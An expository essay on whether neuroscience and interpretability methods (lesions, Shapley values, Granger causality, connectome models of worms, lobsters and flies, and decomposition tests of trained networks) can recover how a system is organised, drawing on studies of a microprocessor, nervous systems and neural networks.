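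*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a backup in the mouse brain. While a mouse waits to make a movement, activity in a planning region on both sides of its brain predicts which movement it will make. In 2016, Li and colleagues briefly silenced this region on one side, and the activity soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, it had not recovered by the end of the wait. Each side can apparently maintain the plan and restore it to the other.

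Testing every pair of the chip's 3,510 transistors would take 6,158,295 experiments, even with a single game. An experimenter looking only for backups could test just the 1,223,830 pairs in which lesioning either transistor alone is harmless. But she would miss backups with three members and cases in which a second lesion undoes the harm of the first.

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) found a case of this second kind in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, which they wrote partly in response to Jonas and Kording. They evolved a network of 19 neurons to play Space Invaders. It scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a person. One of its output neurons, neuron 0, meant "do nothing". Removing this neuron and all 11 of its connections hardly changed the score, but removing only its connection to itself did more damage than removing any other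 single connection.

The self-connection inhibited neuron 0, keeping it quiet while another neuron excited it. Without the self-connection, neuron 0 became overactive, and the network kept outputting the "do nothing" action. When Fakhar and Hilgetag also cut the exciting input, the network played normally again.

To take such combinations into account, Fakhar and Hilgetag ranked the neurons by Shapley value, a measure from game theory. If parts are added one at a time to an empty network, the Shapley value of a part is the change in performance when it is added, averaged over all possible orders. With P and Q, whichever part comes first raises the performance from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each has a value of 1/2. In a study of single lesions, both would score 0. They estimated the values for their network from 1,000 random orders, and neuron 0 came out as the most influential.

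This ranking is odd because the intact network plays about as well without neuron 0. It arises because a Shapley value averages over many networks with other parts missing, and in some of those the self-connection matters a great deal. The importance of neuron 0 therefore depends on whether we mean in the intact network or on average across damaged ones. We can't tell from either ranking what the neuron does, and Fakhar and Hilgetag stress that a Shapley value doesn't reveal a mechanism. They found the mechanism by studying the wiring and activity of the few neurons and connections that the ranking had picked out.

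### What the recordings contained

Jonas and Kording also recorded the chip the way neuroscientists record nerve cells. They treated each time a transistor switched on as a "spike", the brief pulse a nerve cell uses to signal.

Jonas and Kording first looked for tuning, as neuroscientists do when they ask which sights make a visual cell fire. A few transistors fired at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn. But none of the five they show is directly involved in setting the brightness. They suspect that the connection comes from differences between stages of the game. For example, if the screen is dark while the game prepares its data, the transistors handling the data will seem tuned to darkness.

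They then compared transistors with one another. Most pairs in a sample of 64 were only weakly correlated, as they would be if transistors switched more or less independently, but a model that assumed independence did badly at predicting how many would switch together.

An XOR gate shows how weak pairwise correlations can coexist with strong overall coordination. If its inputs A and B are random, no two of the three signals A, B and the output are correlated, yet any two determine the third. If the three signals were independent, exactly one of them would be 1 three times in eight, but this never happens in the gate. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in nerve cells, and often hope to learn from it how the cells interact. Jonas and Kording point out that transistors produce it with very simple interactions.

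Brain scanners and large electrodes pick up the combined activity of many cells. To imitate such recordings, Jonas and Kording averaged the switching of neighbouring transistors in five regions of the chip. Each region had its own rhythms, which weakened at higher frequencies roughly as brain rhythms do. The chip's rhythms are by-products of its computation. This is a reason for caution about Burnston's suggestion that brain rhythms select which function a group of cells performs, because a rhythm that changes with the task may only reflect a different workload.

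Granger causality, the next method, looks for influence by testing whether the past of one signal, X, improves a prediction of another signal, Y, made from Y's own past. If it does, X is said to "Granger-cause" Y. Jonas and Kording applied this test to the five regional averages and correctly identified some of the influences between regions.

| What the method indicated | What engineers know |
|---|---|
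| The decoder affects the status bits, which record facts about recent results | Correct |
| The registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic | Correct |
| In Donkey Kong, the two parts of the decoder communicate | Wrong, they work independently |
| In Pitfall, the accumulator does not affect the registers | Wrong, it does |

A shared cause can make one variable appear to affect another. If a signal reaches X after one step and Y after two, the past of X predicts Y perfectly, although X has no effect on Y.

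In *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, Wang and Kording (2022) returned to the chip to see whether a better method could find the true influences between transistors. They first identified these influences by disturbing individual transistors in the simulator and noting which others changed within half a clock cycle. In one stretch of Donkey Kong, only about 300 of some 36,000 pairs were causal. They then trained a neural network on recordings from half of the transistors, labelled with these results, and tested it on the other half.

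They measured success by average precision, which is roughly the share of reported influences that are real, averaged over strict and lenient thresholds. Random guessing would score about 0.01 on that stretch. Over several stretches, Granger causality and simple correlation both averaged 0.13, and the trained network averaged 0.48. The network did about as well on Pitfall and Space Invaders, although it had trained only on Donkey Kong.

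So the recordings contained more information about causes than the standard methods had extracted. But the network learned to find it by training on many disturbances whose results were known, and neuroscientists have no comparable set of known results for a brain. The approach also did less well on simulated brain scans that differed greatly from those it had trained on. Even with a perfect list of which transistors influence which others, an investigator would still have to work out which of them form the adder.

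Wang and Kording also found that the transistors' influence on one another changed from moment to moment. Disturbing one transistor affected a large part of the chip at one point in a game, only a few transistors at another, and hardly any at a third. A contextualist would expect this of a brain, but it also happened in a chip whose wiring never changes.

The last method in the 2017 study used all 3,510 transistors at once. Non-negative matrix factorization takes a large table of activity, X, and approximates it as the product of two smaller ones:

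X ≈ WH

One of the smaller tables holds a few patterns of activity over time, and the other gives how strongly each transistor follows each pattern. Neither contains negative numbers. Jonas and Kording chose six patterns because six seemed easiest to interpret, and compared them with 25 signals they already knew. Two patterns closely followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it.

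The method had therefore found real features of the chip, though Jonas and Kording thought these revealed little about how it processes information. They also needed the list of known signals to identify the patterns. Someone without the list might have guessed that a very regular pattern was a clock, but would have found the read-write signal much harder to recognise.

### Whether the test was fair

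When Jonas presented the work at a workshop in 2015, some neuroscientists said they had thought of the same idea years earlier, and others accused him of attacking a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Jonas and Kording describe the study as a check on the "naïve use" of various methods.

One objection is that the chip did very little. In the lesion study, a game counted as working once it had drawn a single picture, and nobody played it. Jonas and Kording reply that the simulator was too slow for play, that the hardware for the controls had not been reconstructed, and that a joystick and a few switches would have added little variety. A pass-or-fail result also discards information. Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, notes that damage to a brain is more likely to change behaviour slightly than to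 stop it, so lesions may reveal more about brains than about processors.

It matters more that no behaviour isolated a single operation. Suppose the chip had run one program that did almost nothing but add, and another that was the same except for the addition. Transistors whose removal stopped only the first program would mostly have belonged to the adder. Jonas and Kording agree that lesions would have been far more informative if they had controlled the code, but they say biologists can't do the equivalent. Their defence is only partly convincing. Neuroscientists can't program a monkey's brain, but they put great effort into designing tasks that differ in only one respect, whereas the three games differ in many. The questions about place and order in the virtual town were designed this way.

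Jonas and Kording also applied each method separately, without using the results of one to design the next experiment. The rehabilitation hospital Shirley Ryan AbilityLab acknowledged in its account of the study that the two had not tried every method. Benster describes a sequence they could have tried. An investigator would set the inputs of a single transistor and watch its output, do the same with a handful of transistors until she recognised the gates, and then move on to small circuits such as adders. Finally, she would use the wiring diagram to fit the modules together. This would probably work on the chip if she could tell which transistors to test as a group. Benster concedes that nobody knows what the corresponding modules of a brain are, or whether it has a hierarchy of them.

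Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, called the comparison between brain and chip "provocative, but misleading". He told Science News that brains contain far more backups than processors, respond less predictably and rewire themselves as they learn. A processor can also run any program, whereas in a brain "the software is the hardware". Jonas and Kording accept that generalising from chips to brains calls for caution, but they think the chip should be the easier case. It has one type of component and no randomness, and they could observe and alter everything in it. They therefore see little reason to expect methods that fail on the chip to work on a brain.

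This reply is reasonable for some of the methods but not for every conclusion about brains. Because the chip can run any program, we know before any experiment that it has no transistors specific to Donkey Kong. A brain evolved to do particular things, such as recognising faces, so it could well have cells specific to faces. The chip experiments show that a lesion that abolishes only one behaviour isn't enough to prove that such cells exist, but they don't rule them out.

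Backups and rewiring, however, make lesions harder to interpret in brains than in chips. Hu and colleagues give the example of zebra finches, which stop singing normally as soon as researchers silence a certain brain region but recover their song after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing disrupts downstream circuits, so a researcher who relied on it would overestimate the region's own contribution.

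A test system that is more like a brain would avoid some of these objections. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes trained networks, which researchers can also observe and manipulate completely. But a network large enough to resemble a brain usually has no known explanation. Fakhar and Hilgetag could work out why their lesions had such strange effects because their network had only 19 neurons. Researchers who want a larger system with a known structure can still use the chip, which *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024) lists among the datasets for testing methods for finding causes.

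### The chip still has modules

These experiments provide good evidence that the methods, applied in this way, don't recover the organisation of a processor, but no evidence that the processor can't be explained by its parts. Engineers have a name for each module and know which area of the silicon it occupies and how its outputs depend on its inputs.

Engineers can also recover much of this organisation without the original design. Someone checking that a finished chip is correct may have only a netlist, a list of its gates and their connections. *Highway to HAL* (2019) explains that a netlist is very hard to read because it has no meaningful labels, module boundaries or hierarchy. *SoK* (2026), a survey of two decades of this work, describes four steps for restoring them. The engineer groups the gates, identifies modules, works out which algorithms the modules carry out, and then makes sense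 of the whole.

Repetition helps with the first two steps. A circuit that handles a whole byte often repeats nearly the same small circuit for each bit. *AppGNN* (2022) describes software that looks for these repeated circuits, combines them into candidate modules, and uses formal proofs to match each candidate with a known circuit in a library.

Other researchers train neural networks for the task. One network assigned gates to sub-circuits such as adders and multipliers with more than 80 per cent accuracy, according to *Embracing Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Security* (2022). A newer method, *RELIC-GNN* (2025), is meant to find the registers that hold a circuit's state in netlists with millions of gates.

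Jonas and Kording had a complete wiring list too, but the reverse engineers also know what designers usually build and can look for it. Jonas and Kording remark that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained any. Biologists have no comparable library of circuits for the brain.

The chip's modules interact too strongly to be nearly decomposable in the way that Simon's rooms are. Changing the number in a register can completely change the adder's output, and the clock reaches almost every part of the chip, like the corridor that joined the rooms. The modules are still easy to study separately because they affect one another through only a few wires. The adder passes on its result and a final carry, but not its intermediate steps. A register receives the same byte, 12, whether the adder was given 5 and 7 or 4 and 8. An engineer who understands the adder can therefore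 replace hundreds of details with "adds two bytes", much as Simon's investigator replaced a room with its average temperature.

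## Whether a complete wiring diagram explains a nervous system

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses through which they pass signals, roughly like a netlist, which records how a chip's components are connected. But engineers who have a netlist also know how each transistor behaves. Anatomists who trace neurons through electron-microscope images don't learn how easily each neuron fires, how strongly each synapse acts or, in many cases, whether it excites or inhibits the next cell. Studies of worms, lobsters and flies differ on how much these gaps matter.

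### What the worm's map left out

The roundworm *C. elegans* was the first animal with a complete connectome, which *The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026) dates to 1986. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) puts the worm's nervous system at 302 neurons and roughly 6,702 synapses. Biologists have used the map to work out how particular circuits turn sensation into movement. For example, the neuron AVJ has synapses onto AVD, which is active when a stimulus makes the worm back away. This suggests that AVJ helps coordinate backward crawling, and experiments have shown that AVD responds when AVJ is activated.

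Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested the wiring diagram on a much larger scale in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They engineered worms in which a pulse of light could activate one neuron while a microscope recorded the others. They used 113 worms, activated a neuron every 30 seconds, and covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all the pairs in the head. By a strict statistical standard, 1,310 pairs, or 6 per cent, were functionally connected, meaning that activating one neuron reliably changed the other. In many pairs joined by a synapse, activating one neuron reliably produced no response in the other.

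A synapse count describes only the direct link between two neurons, but a signal can also take indirect routes. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the whole network. They took connection strengths from the synapse counts, estimated their signs from gene activity, and made standard assumptions about timing. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to respond more strongly, but over all pairs the predictions had an R² below zero. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that predicts the average response for every pair, so the simulation did worse than a model that used no wiring data.

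They then chose the strengths and signs that best fitted the recordings, using only connections that anatomists had seen. The fit improved but was still poor, which suggests that the map was missing some connections.

Neurons also release signalling molecules, including small proteins called neuropeptides, that drift through the surrounding fluid to cells the neurons don't touch. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that have trouble releasing these molecules, and the wiring predicted their responses somewhat better than those of ordinary worms. A neuron called RID, which has few and weak outgoing synapses, strongly activated three types of neuron in ordinary worms but had little or no effect on them in the mutants. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only through these molecules, and they consider this a lower bound. Neuropeptides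 can also reverse the apparent sign of a wired connection. The neuron AFD, for example, has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY, but its neuropeptides make the overall effect excitatory.

The measured responses predicted which neurons are active together in an undisturbed worm better than the wiring did. But each response combines the effects of every route between two neurons, so, like the table of the series circuit's outputs, it shows what follows from an input without showing how. Randi and colleagues also activated only one neuron at a time. An AND gate tested this way would seem disconnected from both of its inputs, because switching on one input while the other is off never changes the output. The worms were also immobilised, and came from a strain that crawls at no more than about a fifth of the normal speed.

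The missing signals also affect how an investigator would divide the worm's nervous system into parts. Simon proposed finding subsystems by recording who interacts with whom. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* groups neurons by simulating the wiring, and these groups differ from six communities other researchers found in the measured responses. The comparison is rough because the two sets of neurons don't match exactly. Still, someone who looked for nearly decomposable subsystems in the wiring alone could easily misplace their boundaries.

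### One rhythm from many circuits

Even with a map of every connection that matters, it is hard to work out the strengths of the connections and the properties of the cells from what the circuit does. A small circuit in crabs and lobsters shows why. The stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of neurons that controls the stomach muscles, produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire bursts in a fixed order. The PD group, part of the pacemaker, fires first, followed by LP and then PY.

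Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simplified the circuit to three model cells and seven inhibitory synapses. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, which gave 150 combinations of cells. Each synapse could take five or six strengths, from zero to strong enough to hold the receiving cell's voltage almost fixed, for 135,000 combinations of synapses. They simulated all 20,250,000 possible circuits.

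About 20 per cent of the circuits fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then compared 15 features of each rhythm, such as the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent of the total, all 15 features fell within the range of the real animals. These circuits included all 150 combinations of cells. Across them, six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum, but the synapse from LP to PY was almost always weak, as it is in the animal.

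The range of settings hardly narrowed when the rhythms had to be more alike. Prinz and colleagues picked one circuit with a medium-speed rhythm and found 633 that matched it to within 10 per cent on every feature. Across this group, the strengths of most synapses still covered the full range. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* reports a similar result for a different set of simulated circuits whose rhythms had closely matched timing. Seven of the 15 parameters spanned more than 94 per cent of the range the modellers allowed.

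Someone who records a healthy rhythm can therefore rule out about 98 per cent of the candidate circuits, but more than 450,000 remain. She can infer that the synapse from LP to PY is probably weak. The speed of the rhythm also helps identify the version of the pacemaker, because fast, medium and slow rhythms came from different versions. She can say very little about the other synapses.

Knowing only the synapses isn't enough to infer how a circuit behaves. Prinz and colleagues show five circuits with identical synapses but different cells, and only one produces the normal rhythm. In another, the LP cell fires continuously while the other two cells are silent, and in a third, LP and PY fire in the wrong order. Even a connectome that included the exact strength of every synapse couldn't show which of these circuits an animal has. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic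 than intrinsic conductances* reports tests of 100 simulated circuits with different settings and similar rhythms. The rhythm tolerated changes to the synapses better than changes to the cells' own electrical properties, which a connectome leaves out.

When different settings give the same behaviour, averaging over animals can also mislead. Suppose a rhythm needs two quantities whose product is 16. One animal has 2 and 8, and another has 8 and 2. The averages are 5 and 5, whose product is 25, so a model built from them would not produce the rhythm, even though both animals are healthy. If an experimenter lowers the first quantity by 1, the product drops to 8 in one animal and to 14 in the other. Two laboratories could run this experiment correctly and disagree about how important the first quantity is.

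In *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, Marder (2018) reports something similar in real crabs. The rhythm copes well with large changes in temperature, acidity and other conditions, but it crashes under extreme changes, and the crashes reveal differences between animals that looked alike.

In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues dispute the claim that animals really are built with such different settings, and question whether a database of simulations can settle the matter. The objection is reasonable, because a circuit that works in a computer may never occur in a lobster. Marder cites experiments in which many of the important quantities varied two- to sixfold between animals, which is real variation but much less than the simulations allowed. A living circuit must also keep working when hormones and other chemicals alter it,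 and Prinz and colleagues acknowledge that this could exclude many of their solutions.

Even if lobsters use only a few of the solutions, an investigator doesn't know which ones, so the problem of inference remains. One response is to estimate the whole range of settings consistent with a recording instead of looking for a single best one. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* describes a method for doing this in a version of the pyloric circuit with 31 parameters. An investigator can then ask which changes compensate for one another and which predictions hold across the range.

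### Fly models that predicted activity and behaviour

Modellers have had more success with the wiring of the fruit fly, whose brain has about 140,000 neurons. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues modelled the pathways that detect motion, using 45,669 neurons of 64 types. They assumed that neurons of the same type share the same properties, and that ten synapses between two given types are exactly twice as strong as five. These assumptions reduced the number of unknown parameters from more than a million to 734.

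They set these numbers by training the network to estimate motion in videos, without using any recordings from flies. They trained 50 versions, which reached different settings, and compared the ten best with the results of 26 earlier studies. Together, the ten correctly predicted whether a cell prefers light or dark for all 32 cell types in which experimenters had established this. They also identified T4 and T5, the first cells in the pathway that respond to the direction of movement.

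Neither the wiring nor the task was enough alone. When Lappalainen and colleagues kept the wiring but chose the 734 numbers at random, the model still predicted preferences for light and dark well, but not for direction. When they kept the task but gave the model only the types of cell that connect, without the detailed wiring between cells, it predicted activity poorly.

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* describes a model of more than 125,000 neurons. Every neuron follows the same simple rule: it adds up its inputs, the total decays over time, and the neuron fires if the total reaches a threshold. The only free parameter was the strength of a single synapse, which the researchers set so that sugar-sensing neurons would activate the neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. The model then predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments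 confirmed most of its predictions.

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, applied the same rule and numbers to a map of another fly's brain and nerve cord, with 172,433 neurons. They tested 15 pathways whose role in behaviour was already known. Seven passed all three tests: they carried a signal, met a criterion written down beforehand, and stopped working when the researchers shuffled the wiring but kept each neuron's number of connections.

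Some passes are less impressive than others. The sugar pathway passed, but the synaptic strength in the earlier model had been chosen to make that pathway work. Two other passes involve steering neurons. Activating one of these neurons increased activity in the leg neurons on the same side, as the criterion required, but in a simulated body this turned the fly away from that side, whereas a real fly turns towards it.

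The model's failures help show what the connectome lacks. In a live fly, the neuron that triggers an escape jump drives a leg muscle's motor neuron partly through electrical junctions, which the connectome doesn't record. In the model, the signal didn't reach the motor neuron until Minnick and colleagues added a connection by hand. Steering neurons act partly by reducing existing activity, which they can't do in a model that has no activity until someone stimulates it.

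The same network then controlled a simulated fly in nine arenas, where it found 95 per cent of 32 odour sources, compared with 18 per cent after shuffling. The wiring supplied the tendency to approach, but a rule written by Minnick and colleagues did the steering. The rule calculates the turn from the difference in odour between the fly's left and right sides, and multiplies it by one number from the network, the balance between neurons that favour approach and neurons that favour avoidance. That number was 1.41 with the real wiring and 0.11 with the shuffled wiring. In a smaller test, the fly with shuffled wiring found on average 0.1 of three sources, but 2.55 when the experimenters fixed the number at 1.44. The researchers' conclusion that "the navigation comes from the measured wiring" is therefore too strong, and they themselves say they haven't shown that the connectome computes the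 turn.

### Whether real wiring beats shuffled wiring

Comparisons with shuffled wiring can also be unfair if modellers tune the unknown parameters on the real wiring and reuse them for the shuffled version. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, demonstrates this by rotating every connection in the motion model by 180 degrees. The rotated network should do almost as well as the original, because it performs the same calculation on an upside-down video, and Liu knew parameter values that brought its error within about 0.07 of the original's. With the original's parameters, however, its error was 7.01, compared with 5.25 for the real wiring and 5.77 for a network that always reports no motion. It also did worse than a network whose connections Liu had scrambled.

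A fair test gives each wiring its own best settings, as long as those settings agree with what biologists have measured. That second condition reversed the result for the mushroom body, the part of the fly's brain that learns about odours. Its Kenyon cells respond to odours, and changes at their output synapses store what the fly learns. The real output wiring scored 0.09 higher in memory accuracy than a shuffled version, both with shared settings and when Liu tuned each version separately. But one type of Kenyon cell is known to be unusually excitable. When Liu kept only the settings in which this type made up more than its share of the active cells, the real wiring scored 0.09 lower than the shuffled version.

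Imaging suggests that the excitable type makes up about 44 per cent of the active cells, and near that value the model with the real wiring learned in only one of 120 settings. Real flies do learn, so the model must be missing or misrepresenting something, and its poor performance doesn't mean that the fly's wiring is bad for learning.

The fly's internal compass tracks its heading with a bump of activity on a ring of neurons. Another claim, that this bump depends on how the neurons are wired, held up in every test. The real wiring could maintain the bump in darkness at 42 per cent of 400 settings, while two thoroughly rewired versions could not maintain it at any setting.

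Other work also suggests that how much exact wiring matters depends on what one wants to explain. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) finds that, in a network of the 3,013 neurons of a fly larva, the overall size of the response depends on the number and strength of neurons' connections, whereas the route an input takes depends on exactly which neurons connect. In *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026), the most accurate vision models had connections rewired across the brain regardless of distance. Real wiring has to fit inside a head, so there is no reason to expect it to be the best wiring for one task. The map itself can also contain errors. According to *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026), two reconstructions of the compass circuit can differ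 as much as two flies do, and the differences can stop a trained model from working.

### When the map was enough

The motion pathway was a favourable case because biologists knew what it does. Training replaced hundreds of unknown measurements with the requirement that the network detect motion. For most circuits, nobody can specify the task so precisely. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) instead inferred a task from the wiring. He predicts that six types of cell in the fly's visual system detect the orientation of edges, and leaves the prediction for others to test.

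The behaviour of the individual neurons also mattered. Many neurons early in the fly's visual system don't fire spikes, so a simple equation describes them fairly well, and the same cell types repeat across the eye. The pyloric circuit has far fewer neurons, but its rhythm depends on electrical properties that differ from cell to cell.

Even training on a known task did not fully determine what the models predicted about individual cells. The 50 trained motion models fell into three groups according to their predictions for T4c, a cell that responds to upward motion in real flies. The group that predicted this correctly had an average task error of 5.297, and a group that predicted a response to downward motion had 5.316, so task performance barely separated them. Measuring the direction that T4c prefers in a fly identifies the right group and also settles whether two of the cells that feed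 into T4c prefer light or dark.

*Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* also reports, from theoretical work, that recordings from a small subset of neurons can distinguish between models with identical wiring. But this works only if the model includes the connections that matter. Randi and colleagues fitted the strength and sign of every connection in their model of the worm to their measurements and still got poor predictions.

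It also helps if each neuron connects to few others. Lappalainen and colleagues trained artificial networks to recognise handwritten digits, then tried to recover the activity of each network's neurons from its wiring and its task. When 10 per cent of the possible connections existed, the recovered activity correlated at 0.85 with the true activity. At 80 per cent, the correlation was 0.38. With rough estimates of the connection strengths as well, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density. This gives some support to Simon's hope that a mostly empty world is easier to understand, although a network with few connections may still have strong ones.

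A modeller can sometimes find out in advance which missing measurement matters. Liu checked 52 pairs, each made up of a claim about wiring and an unmeasured quantity, to see whether learning the quantity's approximate value could reverse the claim. It could in only two pairs, both involving the share of excitable cells among the active Kenyon cells.

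## Whether trained neural networks are nearly decomposable

Simon expected weak links between the parts of an organism because natural selection can improve a separable part without upsetting the rest. Training a neural network depends less on separable parts, because each step calculates which small change to each weight would improve the network's predictions, and so can adjust two strongly linked parts together as easily as one part alone. Some trained networks may still be nearly decomposable, but Simon's evolutionary argument gives little reason to expect it, so researchers have to measure the interactions.

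### How Simon's conditions fit a network

Simon's definition requires a set of variables, a measure of how strongly they interact, and a grouping that puts the strong interactions inside the groups. A network has candidates for all three. For example, the variables can be the activations of neurons or features, and the weights can measure how strongly they interact.

His theorem also assumes a system that evolves over time under fixed equations, which describes a transformer poorly. In the two-room building, the same equations hold at every moment, and the temperatures drift towards a common value. The difference between the short run and the long run depends on this. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of blocks, and its activations have not settled when it stops. Running the last block again on its own output would usually give a different vector. The model does run again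 for every token it writes, but each new token changes the input.

Layers can't be treated as time steps either, because each block has its own weights. Suppose a neuron passes only 1 per cent of its activity to a neuron in the next layer, and the layer after that multiplies what it receives by 100. The signal then returns to full strength, even though the first link looked weak. The same thing could happen in the building only if its walls changed partway through.

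The residual stream resembles the consumption sector in Simon's economy, which has strong links to most other sectors. A transformer with 24 blocks has 48 layers and 1,128 pairs of layers, and in every pair the earlier layer can influence the later one directly. An investigator could describe the corridor in the two-room building with one temperature, but a large model's stream carries thousands of numbers for each token. Her best hope is that most of those numbers have little effect on any given component.

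Without the theorem, we can still ask the more modest question of whether, on the inputs a network normally receives, its parts affect one another mainly through a few summary quantities, as a chip's adder and registers do.

### Three measures of interaction

Researchers can judge how strongly two parts of a network interact by the size of the weights between them, by how far their activities vary together, or by what happens to one when they change the other. These measures can disagree completely. Suppose a neuron computes

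y = 5a − 5b + d

and that in the available data a always equals b, c always equals d, and a and d vary independently. Another neuron, z, puts out 5e − 100 when that is positive and 0 otherwise, and e never exceeds 1.

| Link | Weight | Statistical dependence | Effect of raising the input alone by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d to y | 1 | Perfect | y rises by 1 |
| a to y | 5 | None | y rises by 5 |
| c to y | 0 | Perfect | None |
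| e to z | 5 | None | None |

An investigator who relied only on the data would group c with y and leave out a. One who relied on the weights would group a with y, leave out c, and also group e with z, although e never affects z.

The size of a single weight also means little until we know what happens to the signal later in the network. Many networks use neurons that pass on positive totals unchanged and block negative ones. If we double all the weights into such a neuron and halve all the weights out of it, the network computes exactly what it did before.

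Causal effect is closest to what Simon meant by coupling, since e in the building determined how much one cubicle's temperature changed another's. But the measured effect depends on how large a change the experimenter makes. Suppose an attention head is choosing between two tokens, and one component gives the favoured token a lead of 10 points. The head then puts 99.995 per cent of its attention on that token. Removing the whole lead lowers the token's share to 50 per cent. But a very small change to the lead has almost no effect, and extrapolating from it would predict a drop of only about 0.05 percentage points. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this problem in its own measurements, which rely partly on the effects of very small changes.

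They used several measures on attention in a small language model. In an attention layer, each token produces a query and a key, and the match between one token's query and another's key determines how much attention passes between them. Bushnaq and colleagues had divided the weights that make queries and keys into smaller pieces. They calculated from the weights how strongly each query piece interacts with each key piece, and then how much each pair contributes on a particular text. Even the first calculation needed one fact from the data, because the weights don't show whether a piece is usually active in the positive or negative direction, and so whether a pair raises or lowers attention.

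The measures agreed for one pair. The weights suggested a strong interaction between tokens a short distance apart, and attention to recent tokens dropped sharply when the researchers removed the query piece, but not when they removed any other query piece. In general, though, a piece can respond strongly to an input without affecting the output, because later layers can suppress its effect.

### Choosing the coordinates

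All of these measures presuppose a choice of variables, and the choice can decide the answer. Take a layer that computes

y₁ = x₁ + x₂

y₂ = x₁ − x₂

A layer that computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂ looks inseparable in terms of x₁ and x₂, because both outputs depend equally strongly on both inputs. If we instead describe the input by u = x₁ + x₂ and v = x₁ − x₂, the same layer computes y₁ = u and y₂ = v, so it consists of two systems that don't interact.

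The two-room building has the same property. The difference between the cubicles in room A shrinks at its own rate, whatever happens in room B, and so does the difference between the rooms' averages. This is true for every value of e, including 1, when the rooms are no longer thermally distinct. Simon's claim about weak coupling had content because he had already chosen the temperatures of individual cubicles as his variables.

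We can separate any linear map in this way if we can choose one set of coordinates for the inputs and another for the outputs. Singular value decomposition turns the map into a set of one-to-one links, each from one combination of the inputs to one combination of the outputs. Every linear layer therefore separates in some coordinates, so we learn nothing about a particular layer by finding that it does. The same is true of a stack of linear layers, because the stack is itself a linear map.

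Nonlinear neurons change this. Suppose three neurons read the same two inputs and compute

max(0, x₁), max(0, x₂) and max(0, x₁ + x₂)

In the coordinates x₁ and x₂, the last neuron reads both. If we use x₁ and s = x₁ + x₂ instead, the middle neuron reads both, because x₂ = s − x₁. Three neurons that read in three different directions can't each have their own coordinate when there are only two. We could add a third, as superposition fits three colours into a plane, but the coordinates would no longer be independent, since any two would determine the third.

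If we allowed any nonlinear coordinates, the question would become trivial again, because we could define one of the variables to be the network's final answer. Any serious test therefore needs a further requirement on what counts as a part.

### Splitting a classifier by class

In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) propose a test for classifiers, networks that sort inputs into classes. They make one component for each class by copying the network and learning which half of its units to remove, without changing the remaining weights. Each component scores its own class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

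A network passes if its components meet three conditions. Together, they must agree with the original network on at least 90 per cent of the hardest inputs, which are the fifth of the data where the original's top class leads the runner-up by the smallest margin. Each component must be at least 30 per cent smaller than the original. No two components may overlap by more than 0.5, where overlap is the number of units in both divided by the number in at least one.

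| Network | Task | Disagreement on hard inputs | Largest overlap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small, a language transformer | 14 topics (DBPedia-14) | 5.2% | 0.36 | Pass |
| BERT-small | 4 news topics (AG News) | 21.3% | 0.40 | Fail |
| ResNet-34, an image network | 10 kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | Above 10% | Below 0.5 | Fail |
| DeiT-small, an image transformer | 10 kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | Above 10% | Below 0.5 | Fail |

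The requirement that components differ rules out methods that make a network smaller without dividing it. When Lee and colleagues used a standard pruning method that removes individual weights, the disagreement on DBPedia-14 was only 1 per cent, but the overlap was 0.99, which means the method had kept nearly the same subnetwork for every class.

Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers largely pass and image networks largely fail. Their results hardly support this, because the same language network passed on one task and failed on the other. They suggest the results differ because each component has to cover a broader range when there are only four classes, but they note that the two tasks also differ in vocabulary and subject matter.

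Even the pass is less impressive than it looks. Two randomly chosen halves of a network share about a quarter of its units and together contain about three-quarters, so their overlap is about 0.33. The most similar components on DBPedia-14 were only slightly more alike, at 0.36, and each shared about 53 per cent of its units with the other. With 14 components that each keep half of the network, the average unit belongs to seven of them. The network can therefore use different halves of its units to recognise different topics, but it doesn't have separate units for each topic. One component disagreed with the original on about half of its hard inputs, and the others compensated for this when the scores were compared.

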